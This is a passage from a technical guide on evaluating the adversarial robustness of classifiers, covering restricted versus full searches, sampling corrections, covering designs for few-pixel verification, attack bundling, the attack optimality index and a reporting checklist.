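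De Palma and colleagues show that how an evaluator treats undecided cases can hide adversarial examples. The usual algorithm for finding a sufficient set of features fixes a feature again if the verifier times out on it, which restricts every later search. In an example with nine medical features, the verifier timed out on the seventh. It then proved that freeing the eighth was harmless if the seventh was fixed again, but found an adversarial example when both were free. In their larger experiments, leaving undecided features free was crucial for finding adversarial examples.

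### Correcting an average from a sample

An evaluator who only needs an average doesn't have to run the full search on every input. One option is to run the restricted search on all the inputs and the full search on a random sample, then subtract the average difference:

corrected average = mean of s(x) over all inputs − mean of s(x) − r(x) over the sample.

Suppose the restricted search finds an average distance of 0.021 over 10,000 inputs. On a random sample of 400 of these inputs, the restricted search's distance exceeds the full search's by 0.015 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.020. The corrected average is 0.021 − 0.015 = 0.006. Its standard error is 0.020/√400 = 0.001, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.004 to 0.008.

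For XGBoost on mnist, the pruned search took 3.4 minutes for 10,000 inputs and the full search took 23.9. Running the full search on 4% of those inputs would add only about a minute, bringing the total to 4.4 minutes. The mixed search took 4.7 minutes and barely changed the average.

But the correction isn't always the best use of the sample. The same formula can be written as

mean of r(x) over the sample + (mean of s(x) over all inputs − mean of s(x) over the sample).

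The first term is the plain average of the 400 full distances, and the rest adjusts for how unusual the sample is. This adjustment helps only if the differences vary less from input to input than the minimal distances do. In the example above, they probably don't. If the minimal distances have a standard deviation of 0.006, the plain average of the sample has a much narrower 95% interval, about 0.0054 to 0.0066. The evaluator could then skip the restricted search.

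Pairing the two searches works better when the overestimate is small and varies little between inputs. Suppose the minimal distances average 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.05, while the differences between the two searches average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01. With 400 inputs, the plain average is accurate to about ±0.005 and the corrected average to about ±0.001.

To estimate adversarial accuracy, the evaluator only needs to sample from the inputs where the restricted search failed, because any adversarial example it found is already valid. On GROOT forests for roadsafety, the pruned search found no adversarial example for 34.3% of the inputs, but about 44% of those had one. Checking 400 random failures with the full search would estimate the true adversarial accuracy of 19% to within about 1.7 percentage points, compared with about 3.8 points for checking 400 inputs from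 the whole test set.

All these intervals assume a random sample. The sample should exclude the inputs used to choose the free features, because the chosen subset may suit them unusually well. The full search also has to be exact. If it is a heuristic, the correction only brings the average down to the heuristic's average, which may still be too high. With veritas in its usual mode, the difference has no clear meaning, because veritas then maximises confidence instead of minimising distance.

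The usual formula for the interval can fail if a few inputs account for much of the overestimate. Suppose one input in 200 has a difference of 0.3 and the rest have none. The average difference is 0.0015, but about 13% of samples of 400 would contain none of the affected inputs, and the estimated correction from those samples would be zero.

Inputs without an adversarial example have no distance to subtract. Counting them at the maximum permitted distance in both searches keeps them in the average, which then becomes an average of distances capped at that maximum.

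Timeouts are the hardest problem because the inputs on which the full search times out aren't a random sample, so leaving them out can bias the correction in either direction. It is safer to bound each missing difference, which must lie between zero and the restricted distance. Suppose 20 of the 400 full searches time out, and the restricted distances for those inputs average 0.04. If the other 380 differences average 0.015, the overall mean difference is between 0.014 and 0.016. The corrected average is then between about 0.005 and 0.007, before allowing for sampling error. A verifier's lower bounds for the 20 inputs would narrow this range.

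A time limit on the whole run does less harm, since it only makes the sample smaller if the inputs are in random order.

### Covering every small set of pixels

Under l0, many restricted searches can together cover every allowed change. If no change to a given set of 34 pixels can fool a network, then no change to any four of those pixels can either, so one proof covers all 46,376 sets of four. An evaluator can choose the larger sets so that every possible set of four pixels lies inside at least one of them. Proving that no change to any of the larger sets can fool the network then proves that no four-pixel change can.

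A collection of this kind is a *covering design*, and the larger sets are its *blocks*. Shapira and colleagues illustrate the idea with the Fano plane, a well-known design with seven points, here called A to G, and seven blocks:

ABC, ADF, AEG, BDG, BEF, CDE, CFG.

Each of the 21 pairs appears in exactly one block, so seven proofs replace 21. The reduction is much larger for images. A 784-pixel image of a digit has about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ sets of four pixels and 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five.

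Verifiers need such designs because a single bound covering every few-pixel change tends to be too loose. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (2025) found that an earlier method using a single bound often failed to prove robustness even when only one pixel could change.

Shapira and colleagues built on an earlier verifier, Calzone, which checks the blocks with a fast, approximate method. A failed check doesn't prove that the network is vulnerable, because the bound may be too loose, or fooling the network may require changing more pixels than the attacker is allowed. Calzone therefore splits the block into smaller ones that still cover all the relevant sets. It calls an exact solver only when a block has shrunk to the permitted number of pixels.

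The best covering designs exist only for certain numbers of points, and 784 isn't one of them. So CoVerD, the verifier Shapira and colleagues introduced, starts from a larger design and deletes the points that don't correspond to a pixel. Deleting A, B and C from the design above leaves DF, EG, DG, EF, DE and FG, along with an empty block. These still cover every pair of the remaining four points.

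Choosing the block size involves a trade-off. For one digit image and changes of up to four pixels, CoVerD compared these two designs, among others:

| | Smaller blocks | Larger blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of blocks | 292,561 | 137,561 |
| Average pixels per block | 34 | 41 |
| Success rate of the fast check at that size | 94% | 66% |
| Predicted time | 21.2 minutes | 27.9 minutes |

The larger blocks need fewer checks at first, but many more of these blocks fail and have to be split. CoVerD selected the smaller blocks and proved the image safe in 23.5 minutes on eight graphics processors. It made 659,326 checks, including those on split blocks, and never needed the exact solver. On average, it proved robustness 2.8 times as fast as Calzone for four pixels and 5.1 times as fast for five.

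FocusBranch, the 2026 verifier from Deng and colleagues, no longer requires one block to contain every changed pixel. Each case consists of a set of pixels and a limit on the number of changes outside that set. With eight pixels and up to four changes, for instance, one case might allow at most two changes outside {1,3,7,8}. If the bound for this case is too loose, the verifier can split the set into {1,3,7}, {1,3,8} and {3,7,8}, which together contain every pair from the original four. Once a set cannot be made any smaller, the verifier splits the case by naming one more pixel that changes.

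At five pixels, FocusBranch proved 641 of 740 cases safe, compared with 375 for an improved version of CoVerD and 100 for the original. Each tool had 30 minutes per image, whereas Shapira and colleagues had allowed CoVerD five hours. FocusBranch can also check cases in batches, which the improved CoVerD cannot, so not all of the gain comes from the new way of splitting. At six pixels, FocusBranch's success rate ranged from 8.5% to 88.7%, depending on the network.

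If a verifier proves that no change to five or fewer pixels works and an attack succeeds with six, the minimal l0 distance is exactly six, since l0 distances are whole numbers. Covering designs do not help in this way under l-infinity, because the nearest adversarial example may change hundreds of features at once, and only a block containing all of them would include it.

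## How to report a restricted search and compare attacks fairly

Suppose an evaluator runs a full search and a restricted search on the same four inputs. Both searches are exact and allow an l-infinity distance of up to 0.05.

| Input | Full search | Restricted search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 0.04 | none found |
| Average over successes | 0.025 | 0.0217 |

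The restricted search did worse on two inputs and no better on the others, but its average distance is lower because the average excludes the input it failed on, as with the GROOT forest on roadsafety. Anyone who ranks attacks by average distance would conclude that the restricted search is stronger.

### Keeping the failures in the results

One fix is to average only over the inputs on which both attacks succeeded. For inputs 1 to 3, the full search averages 0.02 and the restricted search 0.0217, so the full search correctly has the lower average. But this leaves out the restricted search's failure on input 4, so the evaluator also has to report the success rates, 100% for the full search and 75% for the restricted one. As more attacks are compared, fewer inputs remain on which all of them succeeded.

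Another fix is to assign each failure a capped distance and include it in the average. If the cap is the permitted distance of 0.05, the restricted average becomes (0.01 + 0.02 + 0.035 + 0.05)/4 = 0.029. Carlini and colleagues accept a cut-off beyond which an attack counts as having failed, provided that the evaluator states it. The evaluator should also state the cap, because it affects the average. If the permitted distance had been 0.10 and the restricted search had still failed, the average would be 0.041. A low cap can hide differences between attacks. With a cap of 0.03, both attacks average 0.0225.

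The median needs no cap if the attack succeeds on more than half of the inputs. Counting the failure as an infinite distance gives a median of 0.0275 for the restricted search and 0.025 for the full search.

The whole robustness curve shows where the two attacks differ. An example at exactly the allowed distance counts as a success here.

| Allowed distance | Adversarial accuracy, full search | Adversarial accuracy, restricted search |
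|---|---|---|
| below 0.01 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 to just below 0.02 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.02 to just below 0.03 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.03 to just below 0.035 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.035 to just below 0.04 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.04 to 0.05 | 0% | 25% |

An evaluator who tested only at 0.025, or only at 0.0375, would find the two attacks equally good.

Carlini and colleagues advise extending the curve until the attack succeeds on every input. They take failure with no limit on distance as a sign that the attack was applied incorrectly. A restricted search can fail this way even when applied correctly, because changing the free features may never flip the decision. Running it once with no limit on distance would therefore show how many inputs it can never attack successfully.

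The false negative rate leaves out timeouts, which made up 69.6% of the pruned searches in one early experiment by Cascioli and colleagues. A results table should therefore separate four groups of inputs: those for which the search found an adversarial example, those for which it proved that no change to the free features would produce one, those for which it timed out, and those it never reached.

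### Taking the best result for each input

When several attacks target the same model, evaluators often report the success rate of the strongest one. This can be misleading, as Goodfellow (2018) showed in *New CleverHans Feature*. Suppose there are 100 inputs and 100 attacks, and each attack succeeds on a different input. Every attack has a success rate of 1%, so the evaluator would report 1%, although the model fails on every input.

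Goodfellow's solution, *attack bundling*, is to take the best result for each input first and average afterwards. He notes that choosing the strongest attack for each case was already common in computer security. Carlini and colleagues included the same rule in their 2019 guidance:

adversarial accuracy = mean over inputs x of [ minimum over attacks a of correct(a, x) ],

where correct(a, x) is 1 if the model still classifies x correctly under attack a, and 0 otherwise. For distances, the evaluator takes the smallest distance that any attack found for each input.

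Suppose a second restricted search, with different free features, finds distances of 0.015, 0.025, 0.03 and 0.04 for the four inputs, an average of 0.0275. Taking the smaller of the two distances for each input gives 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, so the two restricted searches together match the full search.

Combining the results of several restricted searches can still miss the nearest adversarial example. In the earlier three-feature ensemble, that example is at distance 0.03 and changes B and C together. A search over only A and B and another over only A and C both return 0.10, because neither can change B and C at the same time.

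The gain from bundling may be small in practice. Carlini and colleagues say the strongest single attack often comes very close to the combined result. In Goodfellow's test on handwritten digits, bundling was only slightly stronger when each attack had a single start. But evaluators who have already run the attacks can combine them with almost no extra computation if they saved the result for each input.

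Results for individual inputs can also expose mistakes that an average might hide. If a restricted search finds a closer adversarial example than an exact full search on any input, then the full search stopped early, the two searches had different limits, or one of them has a bug.

### Measuring how close an attack comes to the best known result

Average distances don't show how much room for improvement an attack leaves. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, therefore compared each attack with the best result that any attack in a large pool had found for each input. Scionis and colleagues use the same measure in their July 2026 paper and call it the *attack optimality index*. They call the robustness curve built from the best results the *attack frontier*. The index for an attack a is

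(ρ₀ · ε_min − U_a) / (ρ₀ · ε_min − U_best).

Here ρ₀ is the model's accuracy without an attack, and ε_min is the smallest allowed distance at which adversarial accuracy on the frontier reaches zero. U_a is the area under the attack's curve and U_best is the area under the frontier, both measured from zero to ε_min. An attack that matches the frontier everywhere scores 1.

In the four-input example, the full search supplies the frontier:

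- ρ₀ is 1, because the model classifies all four inputs correctly.
- ε_min is 0.04, the distance to the most robust input.
- U_best is (0.01 + 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.04)/4 = 0.025.
- U_a is (0.01 + 0.02 + 0.035 + 0.04)/4 = 0.02625, because the area stops at 0.04 and the failure counts as 0.04.

The restricted search therefore scores (0.04 − 0.02625)/(0.04 − 0.025) = 0.01375/0.015, or about 0.92.

Only input 3 lowered this score. The failure on input 4 had no effect because input 4 is the most robust, so its true distance sets ε_min, and a failure there counts the same as finding the nearest adversarial example.

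A single very robust input can change this. Suppose both attacks find an adversarial example for a fifth input at a distance of 0.40. Then ε_min becomes 0.40, and the restricted search scores 0.76, almost entirely because it failed on input 4. If it had found an adversarial example for input 4 at 0.04, it would score 0.997, even though it would still overstate the distance for input 3 by a sixth.

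An attack can therefore have a high index despite a large relative error. If the distances average 0.01 and ε_min is 0.20, an attack that doubles every distance still scores about 0.95. For a restricted search, the evaluator should also report the ratio of the average distances.

The index also depends on which attacks are in the pool. If they all fix the same features, the frontier is too high, and the index cannot reveal this error. In the three-feature ensemble with only A free, every exact attack would return 0.10 and score 1, although the nearest adversarial example is at 0.03. At least one attack in the pool has to leave every feature free. An exact full search on a random sample would be enough to reveal the problem and could also correct the average.

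Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on the pool of attacks they compared. They warn that the results may be unreliable for models with non-differentiable parts, because every attack in the pool follows gradients. Tree ensembles, for example, would need a different pool, such as one containing the exact attack and the heuristics designed for trees.

### Comparing costs

A comparison between two attacks should use the same search space for both, or it can't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the restriction. Both attacks also need comparable resources.

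For neural networks, an attack's computation is usually measured in *queries*. A query is one pass through the model, either forwards to get an output or backwards to get slopes. AttackBench allowed each attack 2,000 queries per input. Limiting steps instead would have been less fair, since some attacks use several queries per step. AttackBench also kept the nearest adversarial example that each attack found, whereas many implementations return only the last one.

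Queries and running time can rank attacks differently, so evaluators should report both where both apply. On small colour images under l1, the APGD attack used about 1,530 queries and 892 seconds, while PDPGD used about 1,990 queries and 280 seconds. The exact attack on tree ensembles gives a solver a description of the trees instead of querying the model, so running time is the more useful measure there.

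The reported running time of a restricted search should include the time spent choosing the free features. For XGBoost on MNIST, the pruned search was 7.0 times as fast as the full search on 10,000 inputs. But the selection algorithm adds between 100 and 500 full searches and between 100 and 400 pruned ones. This table gives the estimated speed-up if the selection uses extra inputs that take average time.

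| Inputs to attack | Ignoring selection | Cheapest selection | Most expensive selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 7.0 | 3.8 | 1.4 |

Selection adds little work when the evaluator has 10,000 inputs to attack, but it can use up most of the gain with 1,000, the number Scionis and colleagues used for each model and norm. They acknowledge that their own query budget leaves out similar work. Before they could choose a combination of attacks that fits within 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries, they had to run the whole pool of attacks on 17 models.

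When tested on 13 other models, the chosen combinations had an average index within 0.4 percentage points of its value on the original 17. Choosing the free features on inputs separate from the evaluation inputs provides the same kind of check for a restricted search.

Time limits need similar care, since part of a measured speed-up can come from stopping the search earlier. A useful control would be to run the full search with the pruned search's shorter time limit and check whether it finds almost as many adversarial examples in almost the same time.

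Hardware can affect a restricted search's success rate as well as its running time. A faster processor gets more done in 0.1 seconds, so the same search can time out less often and succeed more often on a newer machine. In the February 2024 version of their paper, Cascioli and colleagues reported using an Intel E3-1225 processor with 32 GiB of memory. The solver's version and the number of processor cores it uses can also matter.

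The name of an attack isn't enough to identify it. AttackBench tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found large differences between versions of the same attack. For APGD under l1 on small colour images, the original code had an average index of 90.9%, compared with about 26% for the version in the ART library. By default, ART's version restarted the attack five times instead of once, which used up the queries before it could try smaller distances. An evaluator who used that version would have greatly overstated robustness even without restricting any features.

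### Ranking attacks and ranking models

An evaluator can compare attacks by running them on the same model. For each input, the better attack is the one that finds the closer adversarial example. Comparing models requires the minimal distances, or at least estimates with errors of similar size for each model.

Suppose the true average distances are 0.020 for model P and 0.025 for model Q. If a restricted search doubles the distance for P but raises it by only 30% for Q, the measured distances are 0.040 for P and 0.0325 for Q, and P wrongly appears more robust. The order reverses whenever the ratio of P's inflation factor to Q's (2.0/1.3 = 1.54) exceeds the ratio of Q's true distance to P's (0.025/0.020 = 1.25).

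The results for XGBoost and GROOT forests on mnist showed errors of such different sizes. The problem also occurs outside restricted searches. Croce and colleagues found in 2019 that established attacks overstated l2 robustness mainly for networks trained on l-infinity attacks and networks designed to be provably robust.

Using the same number of free features for each model wouldn't make the errors equal, as in the earlier example of two linear models with 100 features. A better approach is to measure each model's error by running full searches on a random sample, and to treat any difference between models that is smaller than the uncertainty in those errors as unresolved.

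Even when distances are accurate, the ranking of classifiers may depend on which distance and norm are used. Scionis and colleagues ranked ten defended classifiers of large photographs at a range of l-infinity distances, and every classifier changed rank by at least two places across the range. They also compared 20 classifiers of small colour images under four norms. The best under l-infinity ranked between 13th and 16th under the other three, and one trained on l1 attacks ranked first under l1 but 16th under l-infinity.

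To avoid choosing one distance, they divide the area under a model's curve by the area under a *defense frontier*, which uses the largest distance that any model achieved for each input. Under l2, one classifier had an adversarial accuracy of about 70% at the customary distance, compared with 59% for another. But the curves crossed at a larger distance, and the second classifier scored slightly higher over the whole range, 60.4% against 59.5%. Both rankings are valid, because one measures accuracy at a single distance and the other measures it over the whole range. A bank that expects only small changes to its records should give more weight to accuracy at small distances.

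A weak attack is sometimes enough to reject a model. Scionis and colleagues suggest testing a new model with 4,000 queries per input and comparing it with an established model tested with 12,000. If the new model's curve is lower everywhere, more queries can't raise it. This saves two-thirds of the queries, but it doesn't prove that the new model is less robust, because the established model's curve is also only an upper bound. Proving that would require exact distances or a verifier's lower bound for the established model.

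By the same reasoning, a restricted search can show that the model it attacks is less robust than another, but not that the model is more robust. On mnist, the pruned search found an average distance of 0.023 for ordinary random forests. Counting its few failures at the permitted distance of 0.3 raises this to about 0.03. The exact full search found 0.277 for GROOT forests, so the pruned search was enough to show that the ordinary forests were less robust.

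### Planting an adversarial example

An attack that finds nothing may be weak, or there may be nothing to find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, distinguish the two by changing the model so that an adversarial example must exist. Their test for neural networks works on one input at a time:

1. Sample points well inside the permitted distance of the input and other points exactly at that distance.
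2. Keep all of the network except its last layer, and train a new last layer to separate the two groups.
3. Check that the new layer separates them perfectly, so that every point in the outer group is an adversarial example.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network and record whether it finds any adversarial example.

An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the inputs. Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the published evaluations of 13 defenses, and 11 failed. In one case, the attack found an adversarial example for only 4% of the inputs. The evaluation code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. Fixing this and increasing the number of steps from 20 to 75 raised the attack's success rate on the test to 100%. On the real model, the repaired attack cut adversarial accuracy from 60% to at most 1%.

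If random guessing does nearly as well as the attack, the test is too easy for passing it to prove much. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore also try random points, about as many as the number of queries the attack makes. They recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. An attack that doesn't reach that success rate on any version has failed the test.

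A flawed evaluation can still pass the test, and two did. In one, random points succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. In the other, the attack worked properly but aimed to change the model's prediction rather than make it wrong, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes.

Zimmermann and colleagues say that other model types need their own versions of the test. For a tree ensemble, the evaluator could add a small tree that contributes a large value inside a tiny box and zero everywhere else. In the three-feature ensemble, all features start at 0.50 and the total is +3. Suppose the extra tree contributes −4 when A and B are both at least 0.51 and below 0.515. Moving A and B to 0.51 then gives a total of −1, so that point is an adversarial example at a distance of 0.01.

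| Free features | Distance before planting | Distance after planting |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| A and B | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| A | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The planted example has to be closer to the original input than any example the attack has already found. Otherwise, the attack could pass the test by finding one of those again. A narrower box makes the test harder for a heuristic attack.

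Planting an adversarial example in a model can test a restricted search's code and time limit, but not its choice of features. The search will always miss a planted example that requires changing a feature it holds fixed, but this doesn't show how often the real model's nearest adversarial examples require such a change. Measuring that requires comparing the restricted search with full searches on the unmodified model.

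### A checklist for the results section

Carlini and colleagues warn against following their checklist mechanically, since a poor evaluation can satisfy every item, and the same applies to this list. Items marked "inference" follow from the arguments and results above, not from published guidance.

| What to report | Basis |
|---|---|
| The threat model, including the features the attacker can change | Carlini and colleagues |
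| Which of those features the evaluator fixed, and how and on which inputs the choice was made | Inference |
| The outcome for each input, and the best result per input over all attacks | Goodfellow; Carlini and colleagues |
| Separate counts of successes, proofs of no example, timeouts and untried inputs | Inference |
| The whole robustness curve, and the cap used for failures | Carlini and colleagues |
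| The gap between the restricted and full searches on a random sample, for each model | Inference |
| The attack's settings | Carlini and colleagues |
| Queries and running time | AttackBench |
| Time spent choosing features, and both searches' time limits | Inference |
| The result of a planted-example test | Zimmermann and colleagues |

For the four-input example, with invented details for the features and the time limit, a model sentence would be:

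> The restricted search varied 12 of the 50 changeable features, chosen using 200 other inputs, with a limit of one second per input. It found adversarial examples within an l-infinity distance of 0.05 for three of the four test inputs. For the fourth, it proved that changing only those 12 features could not produce one within that distance. Counting that failure as 0.05, the average distance was 0.029, compared with 0.025 for an exact full search of the same inputs.
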